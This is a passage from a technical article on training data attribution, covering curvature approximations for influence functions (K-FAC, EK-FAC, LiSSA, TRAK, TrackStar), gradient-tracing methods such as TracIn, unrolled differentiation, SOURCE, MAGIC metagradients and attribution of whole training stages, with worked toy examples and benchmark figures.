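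The second step uses the form of the gradient. The layer computes $s = Wa$ from its input $a$. If $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to $s$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta a^\top$. Flattened into a vector, this is the Kronecker product $a \otimes \delta$, the list of all products of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $\delta$. The layer's block is therefore

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big] = A \otimes S.$$

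Here $A$ is $1{,}536 \times 1{,}536$ and $S$ is $8{,}960 \times 8{,}960$, about 83 million entries in all. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so we only need to invert these two matrices. The method so far is called K-FAC.

K-FAC treats the size of a layer's input as independent of the size of the gradient at its output. Suppose that, for a single weight, the input $a$ and the output gradient $\delta$ are both 2 on half of the examples and both 0 on the other half. The true curvature is the average of $a^2\delta^2$, which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $\delta^2$, which are both 2, and gets 4.

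The third step corrects errors of this kind. The eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, and there are only $MP$ of them, one for each weight. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient in that direction. In the example with one weight, this gives the correct value of 8. In a real layer, the directions may still be wrong, and this step cannot change them.

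The last step is to invert. With $Q = Q_A \otimes Q_S$ for the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ for the diagonal matrix of measured curvatures,

$$(G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}v \approx Q(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top v,$$

so one rotates the vector, divides each coordinate by its curvature plus the damping, and rotates back. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. For the Qwen layer, the eigenvectors and curvatures come to 96 million numbers, seven times as many as the layer has weights.

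In a transformer, the gradient for a passage is a sum over its tokens, so the passage's curvature depends on how correlated the terms are. A 512-token passage would have 512 times the curvature of one token if the terms were independent, and $512^2$ times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, but used the full sums to measure $\Lambda$.

Once the inverse takes little computation, the training gradients become the bottleneck. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining did, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. The first was a keyword search that picked the 10,000 passages with the most words in common with the query. This saves a lot of computation but misses any influential passage that expresses a similar idea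 in different words. The second was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries at the same time. To fit hundreds of queries into memory, they compressed each layer's $v_q$ to a rank-32 matrix, which hardly changed the scores. For the Qwen layer, this compression would mean storing about 41 times fewer numbers.

### Alternatives and what they discard

Earlier work mostly used iterative solvers. The one that Koh and Liang chose, LiSSA, starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

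$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch and $\alpha$ is a small constant. For large $j$, $\alpha r_j$ approaches the product we want. LiSSA keeps the curvature between layers, but it is slow. In a direction with damped curvature $h$, each step shrinks the remaining error by a factor of $1 - \alpha h$, and $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the steepest direction. A direction a thousand times flatter may then need some 4,600 steps to come within one per cent. Each step costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and every new query starts from the beginning. Stopping early underestimates the flat directions, much as extra damping would.

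Grosse and colleagues compared LiSSA and EK-FAC on small networks and on their model with 810 million parameters. The two methods correlated about equally well with the PBRF, but EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Arnoldi iteration, another iterative method, keeps only the directions of highest curvature, although the inverse shrinks these directions most. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested it on a very small language model and found that Arnoldi iteration's estimates were poor and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples as EK-FAC's.

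Grosse and colleagues took another shortcut by scoring only the feed-forward layers and holding the attention parameters fixed. In the same tests, leaving out attention lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score in the small model from 0.612 to 0.523. This omission may be acceptable for questions about facts, but it is serious for an induction head, because the score would leave out the effect of training examples on the head's own weights.

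The simplest alternative is gradient similarity, which replaces the curvature matrix with the identity and compares the two gradients directly. (Similarity methods usually drop the minus sign, so a high score marks an example that lowers the query's loss.) For one layer, Liu and colleagues write the dot product of the gradients of passages $i$ and $j$ as

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} \big\langle a_t^{(i)}, a_s^{(j)}\big\rangle\,\big\langle \delta_t^{(i)}, \delta_s^{(j)}\big\rangle,$$

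where $t$ and $s$ run over the tokens of the two passages. A pair of tokens adds to the score if the layer receives similar inputs at both and the loss calls for similar changes to its outputs. Nothing in this formula discounts directions that thousands of other passages also use. In Grosse and colleagues' comparison, gradient similarity agreed less well with the PBRF than EK-FAC or LiSSA did.

TRAK instead shortens the gradients. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, which turns a vector of millions or billions of entries into a vector $\phi$ of perhaps a thousand, and then works in the smaller space. With the training vectors as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, the scores for a query $q$ are

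$$\tau(q) = \phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top \mathbf{Q},$$

where $\mathbf{Q}$ is a diagonal matrix that scales each example by how badly the model fits it. For vectors of length 1,024, the matrix to invert has only about a million entries. The formula comes from logistic regression, where it has a further weighting matrix and a denominator. According to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), TRAK's developers dropped both after finding that the scores predicted just as well without them. The random matrix is itself a problem, since for a model of 300 million weights it would take up more than a terabyte. *TRAK* (2023) describes software that generates its entries when they are needed and never stores them.

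Random projection roughly preserves dot products. For two gradients of length one, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ after projection to $k$ dimensions, or 0.03 for $k = 1{,}024$. Strong similarities can still be detected, but weak ones can't be distinguished from the error, and in a large corpus nearly all similarities are weak.

TrackStar combines projection with a curvature correction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method projects the gradients and estimates their autocorrelation matrix $R$, the average of $gg^\top$, separately for each block of parameters. $R$ replaces the Hessian. The software also divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size during training, which the Adam optimiser records. TrackStar uses the gradients of the real text, so $R$ is a compressed empirical Fisher matrix, and it loses the curvature between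 blocks and whatever the projection removes. $R$ also includes the gradients of the queries. This reduces the weight of anything the queries have in common, such as a question format, but it also makes a passage's score for one query depend on the other queries in the set.

### What normalisation changes

TrackStar's final step is to scale every corrected gradient $u$ to length one. The score becomes a cosine,

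$$\frac{u_q^\top u_z}{\|u_q\|\,\|u_z\|}.$$

Dividing each score by the length of the training gradient can change the ranking for a query. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient has no such effect, because it scales every score equally. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1, passage A's gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the query's, and passage B's has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The unnormalised scores are 2 for A and 0.9 for B, so A ranks first. After normalisation by the training gradients, B ranks first, although the influence formula predicts that deleting A would change the query's loss more than twice as much as deleting B.

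A normalised score therefore estimates the effect an example would have if all examples' gradients had the same norm. It is no longer the derivative with respect to the example's weight, so multiplying it by $-1/N$ does not predict the effect of deleting the example, and summing the scores of a group does not estimate the group's influence. Normalisation also raises the scores of passages the model already predicts almost perfectly, because their gradients are tiny.

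Sindlinger and colleagues normalise all their scores to stop a few passages with very large gradients from dominating the results. This makes sense when searching for passages related to a query, but a large gradient may also be the reason a passage changed the model.

### Whether better curvature gives better scores

The influence formula is only a local approximation, so a more exact Hessian need not improve its predictions. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using fully connected networks small enough for an exact Hessian and trained on 1,617 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 random seeds per half, giving 5,000 models per setting. They computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of the retrained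 models.

More accurate curvature almost always gave better predictions. The exact Hessian did about as well as the full Gauss-Newton matrix or better, followed in order by Gauss-Newton with layers treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For an eight-layer network, the table shows the percentage of the total drop in predictive accuracy from the exact Hessian to K-FAC that came from each of the four steps. A negative number means that the step improved accuracy.

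| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72 | 19 | 5 |
| Treating layers separately | 13 | 26 | 47 |
| Kronecker directions (EK-FAC) | −2 | 30 | 9 |
| Kronecker curvatures (K-FAC) | 18 | 24 | 39 |

The size of an error in the matrix is a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 3.5 per cent of the matrix error but most of the lost accuracy. The part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton leaves out has no role in the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), but early in training it evidently helped to predict the results of retraining. The percentages do not show how much accuracy was lost in total, and the differences between the methods shrank as training converged.

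It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Hong and colleagues did not test transformers, and they discarded directions of very low curvature instead of using damping. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction in GPT-2-type models and used plain K-FAC. But they applied K-FAC to compressed gradients, where the correction may matter less.

### Costs in 2026

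Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present another open-source attribution library in *Bergson*. They report that the largest models they could handle on one machine with eight A100 processors had 72 billion parameters for gradient similarity and 14 billion for EK-FAC without compression.

Projection raises this limit. Liu and colleagues shrink $a$ and $\delta$ to 64 numbers each, so each layer's gradient has 4,096 entries. Using EK-FAC on four H200s, their library then scored 337 passages per second, each 512 tokens long, for a model of 0.5 billion parameters, and 5.6 per second for one of 110 billion. Gradient similarity scored 6.9 per second at the larger size, so correcting for curvature added little time. In the same benchmark, Bergson scored only 2.9 passages per second with EK-FAC on the smallest model, but it was using full-size matrices. When both libraries used full-size matrices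 on a model of 410 million parameters, they took 223 and 278 seconds for the same task.

At 5.6 passages per second, scanning 10 million passages would take about three weeks, and scanning a trillion-token corpus would take 11 years. Searches for influential text therefore usually cover only a sample of a large model's training data.

Liu and colleagues also measured how projection affects accuracy. They trained three existing models further on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time, and compared the scores with the changes in loss on 64 queries. The table gives the average rank correlation and the time to score all the queries on one B200 processor.

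| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full size | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.40 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.70 (15 s) | 0.42 (50 s) | 0.30 (126 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 s) | 0.33 (289 s) | 0.37 (368 s) |

Projection made little difference to accuracy on the two smaller models, but on the largest it cut the time by a factor of 27 and the correlation by a quarter. These results come from one short training run per model. The times also partly reflect the software, because TrackStar ran in Bergson and EK-FAC ran in Liu and colleagues' own library. Quirke and colleagues also found TrackStar less accurate than full-size EK-FAC on GPT-2, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. They attribute TrackStar's result to compression, but normalisation may have contributed, because their test adds up the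 scores of many examples.

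## Attributing behaviour to individual training steps

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives an example the same score whether the example appeared at the start of training or near the end. Separating the two cases requires following the training run, beginning with a single step.

If step $t$ of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains on one example $z$, the loss on a query $q$ changes, to first order, by

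$$L(q,\theta_{t+1}) - L(q,\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, reverse the sign and add up these changes over every step that used $z$:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

A positive score marks a "proponent", an example whose steps lowered the query's loss, and a negative score marks an "opponent". If we score each step by the true change in loss instead of the first-order estimate, the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training. There is no unique way to divide the true change among a batch of $b$ examples, but the first-order estimate is a sum over the batch, so each example receives $1/b$ times its own term.

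Most of the methods that follow can be illustrated with a model that has one parameter, $\theta$. It starts at 0 and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, in that order, with learning rate 0.5 and loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. Each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current number, to 0.5, 1.25 and then 3.625. The loss on the query 3 starts at 4.5 and falls to 3.125, 1.531 and then 0.195. At the first step, the query's gradient is $-3$ and the example's is $-1$, so TracIn estimates a fall of $0.5 \times 3 \times 1 = 1.5$, while the true fall is 1.375. At the last step, the estimate is 4.16 and the true fall is only 1.34. This estimate is much worse because the step is large enough to carry $\theta$ past 3.

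Pruthi and colleagues trained a network of 240,000 parameters on handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and true changes at each step. They lowered the learning rate for this experiment, which makes a first-order estimate more accurate.

### The checkpoint version

The full sum needs the parameters at every step, which developers rarely keep. Pruthi and colleagues therefore evaluate both gradients at $C$ saved checkpoints:

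$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i}).$$

The derivation assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It replaces the parameters at each visit with those at the next checkpoint.

This can change a score's meaning. If the only checkpoint in the example above comes at the end, where $\theta = 3.625$, the scores are 0.82 for the 1, 0.51 for the 2 and $-0.74$ for the 6. The 6 is now an opponent, even though the step on it lowered the query's loss, because the parameter is already too high at 3.625 and another step on the 6 would raise that loss. Pruthi and colleagues themselves interpret the formula as approximating what an example would do if training visited it at each checkpoint, so it can even score an example that was never in the training data. They also consider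 it an improvement that the formula ignores the order of the examples, since another run would use a different order. But this is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what happened in one particular run.

The choice of checkpoints also affects the scores. Gradients are small late in training, and on the digits a single checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. Pruthi and colleagues also used self-influence, an example's score for its own loss, to look for mislabelled photographs. An early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs and a later one turned up more trucks, which they suggest is because the network learned to recognise different classes at different times.

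### Layers, parameters and optimisers

An inner product is a sum over parameters, so a TracIn score splits exactly into contributions from layers, or from single weights:

$$\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta) = \sum_{\text{layers }\ell}\;\sum_{j\in\ell}\frac{\partial L(q,\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial L(z,\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

Each term estimates how much the query's loss changed because that weight moved. Pruthi and colleagues often computed only the terms for the last layer to save time.

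A layer can have a large share without being mainly responsible for the behaviour. For example, suppose a network has two weights in sequence, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and its output for the input 1 is $ab$. With squared-error loss, the shares of $a$ and $b$ are in the ratio $b^2 : a^2$, or 4 to 1. The first weight gets four fifths of the credit only because the second doubles the effect of any change to it. Shares can also have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Describing the same layer in rotated coordinates changes the shares of its individual weights but not the layer's total, so a ranking of weights depends partly on the choice of axes.

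The formula also assumes plain SGD. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a running sum $v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + g_t$ of past gradients $g_t$ and moves the parameters by $-\eta v_{t+1}$. A gradient then goes on moving the parameters after its own step. For constant $\eta$, its full credit is

$$\sum_{j\ge t}\eta\,\mu^{\,j-t}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_j)^\top g_t,$$

which pairs one training gradient with the query's gradients at many later steps. With $\mu = 0.9$, only a tenth of the total push happens at the step itself, and about 65 per cent within the first ten.

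Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each coordinate of the running average by the typical size of that coordinate's recent gradients, $\sqrt{v_j}$, where $v_j$ is now a running average of squares. If we treat these sizes as fixed, the momentary inner product becomes

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{\sqrt{v_j}+\epsilon}\,\frac{\partial L(q,\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial L(z,\theta)}{\partial\theta_j},$$

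where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are usually a hundred times smaller than another's gets a multiplier a hundred times larger, and this can reorder the examples. The sizes are not really fixed, however. An unusually large gradient raises $v_j$ and so shortens the steps that other examples cause, for around a thousand steps at the common setting of 0.999 for the running average. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero that comes from no example at all. Pruthi and colleagues expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form under other optimisers, but for Adam the unweighted inner product is a rough stand-in.

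### Credit and the effect of removal

For each step in the earlier run on 1, 2 and 6, the table compares the step's immediate effect with how the final loss on the query 3 would change if training skipped only that step.

| Example | Fall in query loss at its step | TracIn | Change in final loss if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 1.500 | −0.070 |
| 2 | 1.594 | 1.875 | −0.164 |
| 6 | 1.336 | 4.156 | +1.336 |

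Every step lowered the query's loss, yet skipping either of the first two would have given a better final model. Without the step on the 1, the parameter ends at 3.5 instead of 3.625, and the final loss falls from 0.195 to 0.125. The first step moved $\theta$ towards 3, but the step on the 6 later carried it past 3, so the remaining effect of the first step left it further away. For the last step, the true change in loss at that step equals its true effect on the final loss, because no steps follow it.

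Credit along the path also depends heavily on the order. If the same numbers are used in the order 6, 2, 1, the 6 moves $\theta$ directly to 3 and is credited with 4.5, while the 2 and the 1 become opponents.

Pruthi and colleagues prefer path credit because leave-one-out effects can miss the influence of duplicates. Path credit avoids this problem because it doesn't measure the effect of removing an example. It can therefore assign an example a large share of the fall in loss even if removing that example would have changed nothing or would have helped.

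### Carrying a change through the later steps

To estimate the effect of a removal, one has to follow the missing push through the rest of training. This is unrolling. Suppose that leaving out $z$ at step $s$ displaces the parameters by $\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$. The next step computes its gradient from a slightly different place. If $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$, that gradient differs by about $H_k\delta_k$, so

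$$\delta_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k.$$

Repeating this to the end of training gives

$$\delta_T \approx (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

and the estimated change in the query's loss is $\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\delta_T$. TracIn instead uses the query's gradient at step $s$ and leaves out all the matrices.

In the example with three numbers, the curvature is 1, so each later step halves a displacement. Removing the step on the 1 displaces $\theta$ by $-0.5$, which shrinks to $-0.25$ and then $-0.125$, exactly the change from 3.625 to 3.5. The gradient of the query's loss at the end of training is 0.625, so the estimated change in that loss is $0.625 \times (-0.125) \approx -0.078$, close to the true $-0.070$.

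In a real network, what happens to a displacement depends on its direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps shrink it to less than 1/30,000 of its original size where the curvature is 1, but leave 99 per cent of it where the curvature is 0.001. The displacement caused by an early step therefore persists mainly in flat directions, and it grows where the curvature is negative.

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced this estimate for neural networks. It defines SGD-Influence as the difference between the actual parameters and those of a counterfactual run with the same starting point and batches, except that one example is removed. The definition does not require a convex loss or convergence, and it applies at any training step.

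Their algorithm works backwards from the last training step, starting with a vector $u$ equal to the query's gradient. At each step, it adds $\frac{\eta_t}{b}u^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$ to the score of every example $z$ in the batch and then replaces $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$. Automatic differentiation can compute $H_t u$ without building $H_t$. One pass back through the training steps scores the whole training set for one query. An example that appeared in several epochs gets the sum of its contributions.

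The pass needs a lot of memory because it uses the parameters from every step. For a model with a billion parameters at 4 bytes each, 100,000 steps would fill 400 terabytes. Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last of 20 epochs. This worked about as well as the full version for finding harmful images to remove, but it misses any effect an example had in earlier epochs, which is often the reason for studying the path.

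The estimate also uses the curvature along the actual training path to predict a different path, and small differences can compound. Hara and colleagues prove an error bound for non-convex losses that grows exponentially in $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, when the learning rate is constant and proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) give a bound that does not grow with $T$ if the learning rate also decays during the run, but they acknowledge that their assumptions simplify real training.

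### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that avoids storing every training step. Instead, it divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessians within each as random draws with a constant average. It estimates these averages, $\bar g_\ell$ and $\bar H_\ell$, from the segment's checkpoints and assumes that different steps are independent.

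A long product of nearly identical matrices then reduces to an exponential. Over a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, a displacement in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. Adding up an example's pushes during the segment, each shrunk by the steps after it, multiplies its average gradient in that direction by

$$F(\sigma) = \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

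apart from a factor of $1/N$. In steep directions this is close to $1/\sigma$, the multiplier of an undamped influence function. In flat directions it levels off at $\eta K$, because training had only $K$ steps in which to move. The damped multiplier $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ behaves in almost the same way if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, a direction of curvature 0.001 gets 9.95 from the first formula and 9.90 from the second.

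Influence functions are therefore roughly the single-segment case, and damping, which earlier looked like a numerical fix, corresponds to how long the model trained. This supports a different interpretation of the score from the proximal Bregman one, which treats damping as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.

Segments also let SOURCE handle training in stages. If a model trains first on dataset $\mathcal D_1$ and then on $\mathcal D_2$, SOURCE computes a first-stage example's effect at the end of the first stage, then shrinks it by the second stage's factors. An ordinary influence function pools the two datasets and assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, which fails if the second stage has overwritten part of what the model learned in the first.

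Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments for most of their tests, on models of up to 120 million parameters. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, so SOURCE takes about as much compute as EK-FAC influence scores multiplied by the number of checkpoints. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, which reduces the multiplier to the number of segments. To save compute, SOURCE estimates an average over possible orders of the data and gives no information about position within a segment. If a component forms abruptly in the middle of a segment, the average gradient and curvature combine values from before and after the change.

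### Exact metagradients

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, drop the approximations and differentiate the training procedure itself. Write $w_i$ for the weight of example $i$, with all weights equal to 1 in the actual run, and $s_t$ for the full state of training at step $t$, including the optimiser's running averages. One step is a function $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t,w)$, and the observable is $f(s_T)$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to the weights is a metagradient, a gradient with respect to a choice made before training. The chain rule gives it in one backward pass:

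1. Start with $\Delta_T = \nabla f(s_T)$.
2. For $t = T-1,\dots,0$, record $\beta_t = \big(\partial h_t/\partial w\big)^\top\Delta_{t+1}$, the effect of the weights through step $t$ alone.
3. Before moving on to the previous step, set $\Delta_t = \big(\partial h_t/\partial s_t\big)^\top\Delta_{t+1}$.
4. Add up the $\beta_t$.

For plain SGD, this is the algorithm of Hara and colleagues. Because the state includes Adam's averages, the same pass also handles momentum, the rescaling of each coordinate and the example's effect on that rescaling. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of attribution while a model acquires a capability, points out that the separate terms $\beta_t$ also divide the exact influence among the training steps.

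The backward pass needs the states in reverse order. The underlying algorithm, REPLAY, stores only a few and reruns stretches of training to recover the rest. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, this takes $T + T\log T$ training steps and requires storing $\log T$ states. With logarithms to base 2, a run of 1,000 steps would need about 10 stored states instead of 1,000, and about 11,000 steps of computation. In practice, they report that each query takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, so a hundred queries would take as much as several hundred training runs. This is feasible for fine-tuning a small model, but not for pretraining a large one. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes answering many queries as recovering a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example, where each MAGIC pass produces one row.

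A second requirement is smoothness, because the derivative is useful only if small changes in the weights change it little. Many standard training routines do not meet this requirement. Engineers can often find a smoother variant, but that can take work, and the attribution then applies to a model trained differently from the one they first planned to study. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, which rules out attribution to the earliest data. *MathaMAGICal* also reports that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe.

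MAGIC also fixes the starting point and the order of the data, so its scores describe one particular model rather than the average outcome of the training procedure. With these fixed, it predicted the effects of removing a random one per cent of the data almost perfectly. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of a removal is still a linear extrapolation. In the example with three numbers, the derivative predicts that removing the 6 will lower the query's final loss by 1.48, but the loss rises by 1.34. This is because the removal takes $\theta$ from 3.625 to 1.25, well past the best value for the query.

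### Path kernels

Adding up a model's changes over training has suggested to some that a trained network is really a kernel machine. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input $x$ with stored training inputs:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where $K$ is a fixed measure of similarity and training sets the constants $a_i$ and $b$. Pedro Domingos argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that gradient descent with very small steps gives any differentiable model this form. Bell and colleagues made the identity exact for ordinary finite steps in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023).

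The exact version takes only the fundamental theorem of calculus. Consider a model with a single output $f(x,\theta)$, trained by gradient descent on all $N$ examples at once, and let $\ell_i'$ be the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to that output. Join $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ by a straight line, $\theta_t(u) = \theta_t + u(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$. The change in the output over one step is the integral of its directional derivative along the line, and the direction is a sum of training gradients. Adding up the steps gives

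$$f(x,\theta_T) = f(x,\theta_0) - \sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{N}\sum_{i}\ell_i'(\theta_t)\,K_t(x,x_i),$$

$$K_t(x,x_i) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(x,\theta_t(u))^\top\,\nabla f(x_i,\theta_t)\,du.$$

The training gradient is fixed at the start of the step, because the optimiser computed it there, while the gradient for the new input varies along the line. TracIn does the same for the query's loss but evaluates its gradient only at the start of the line. In the example with three numbers, the query's gradient averages $-2.75$ over the first step instead of $-3$, which gives $0.5 \times 2.75 \times 1 = 1.375$, the true fall. ExPLAIND, a later method, derives a path kernel for AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay.

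The identity supports less than Domingos's conclusion that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and use it directly for prediction. An ordinary kernel machine uses a similarity measure chosen before training, whereas $K_t$ comes out of the training run and includes whatever internal features the network has learned. The coefficients $\ell_i'(\theta_t)$ also change from step to step, and replacing them with a single coefficient per example makes that coefficient depend on the new input $x$, as Domingos acknowledged. The formula approaches a kernel machine in the usual sense only when the gradients hardly change during training, as in some extremely wide networks.

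The identity also holds for every model that gradient descent can train, so it cannot be evidence that a model has memorised a table or that it has found a general rule. It does not predict the effect of removing an example either. Deleting the example's term from the sum leaves the other terms unchanged, but training without the example would follow a different path, with different kernels and coefficients for all the remaining examples.

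### When an example comes up

The backward methods so far carry the query's gradient through the run, so every new query needs a new pass. Wang and colleagues carry the training example instead. They define its data value embedding at step $s$ as

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

with later steps to the left in the product. This is the displacement that removing the example at that step would cause at the end of training. (Here the learning rate applies to the sum over the batch, so there is no $1/b$.) The dot product with any query's final gradient then estimates the change in that query's loss.

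To compute the embeddings, Wang and colleagues replace each batch's Hessian with the sum of $gg^\top$ over its examples, where $g$ is an example's gradient. Writing $g_s(z)$ for $\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$, they obtain

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\,g_s(z) - \eta_s\sum_{t>s}\;\sum_{z'\in B_t}\big(g_t(z')^\top g_s(z)\big)\,e_t(z'),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. An example starts with its own gradient and then loses a part for every later example whose gradient resembles it. If many later documents also discuss quantum computing, an early one on the subject retains little influence, and if it was one of the few, it retains most of it.

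The method works backwards from the last training step, using compressed gradients that the developer has to save during training. These gradients took up 171 gigabytes for Pythia-410M, a language model trained here on one per cent of a corpus called the Pile. Computing the embeddings afterwards was about 16 times as fast as the equivalent stage of an efficient influence-function method, which has to recompute all the training gradients on the final model.

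The savings depend on strong approximations. Wang and colleagues use SGD's formula for a model trained with Adam and treat the layers as independent. They call their substitute for the Hessian a Gauss-Newton matrix, but it is the empirical Fisher matrix, which can be far from the true curvature when the model fits the data badly. In the example with three numbers, the empirical Fisher gives curvatures of 2.25 and 22.6 at the second and third steps, where the true value is 1.

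Wang and colleagues found that average influence on Pythia's final loss, divided by the learning rate, went through three phases. It was very high briefly at the start of training, then low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. They attribute the first phase to large early gradients that soon shrink, and the later rise to recent examples being followed by fewer similar ones. In a separate test, they chose each training batch for its gradient's similarity to that of a validation batch. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave nearly the same performance as doing it throughout.

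The test supports the practical advice, but a high influence score at the start of training does not show that the particular text mattered. The score compares training on an example with training on nothing in its place, and almost any text might have taught the model the same common words at that point.

In one of their case studies, timing affected which training passage ranked highest. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and used a copy of a training passage about a military video game as the query. After the first epoch, a passage about the history of a war had the highest score, because the passage identical to the query had appeared during the low-influence stretch. After the second and third epochs, the identical passage ranked first.

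### Whole stages of training

Developers often want to assign a behaviour to pretraining or to a particular round of fine-tuning. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how the final model would have differed if training had skipped all the steps in one stage and carried on with the rest. They extend unrolling to a state that holds both the parameters and the momentum. If $\delta$ and $\nu$ are the displacements of the two, and $\lambda$ is now the strength of weight decay, a later step carries them forward by

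$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta_{k+1}\\ \nu_{k+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I\\ H_k+\lambda I & \mu I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta_k\\ \nu_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score of a stage is the sum of the scores of its steps.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues removed every image of a 4 from a set of handwritten digits, then inserted a single 4 at a known training step. That step received a high score for recognising 4s. In another test, a network learned to label photographs of faces as blond or not, using a dataset in which hair colour correlates with gender. They divided training into ten stages and scored each for how much it made the model's output track gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

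Skipping a training stage removes its data, but it also means the model takes fewer steps, undergoes less weight decay, and misses the updates that momentum from earlier steps would have contributed during that stage. To test whether a dataset caused a behaviour, it might be better to replace the stage with an equally long one on neutral data.

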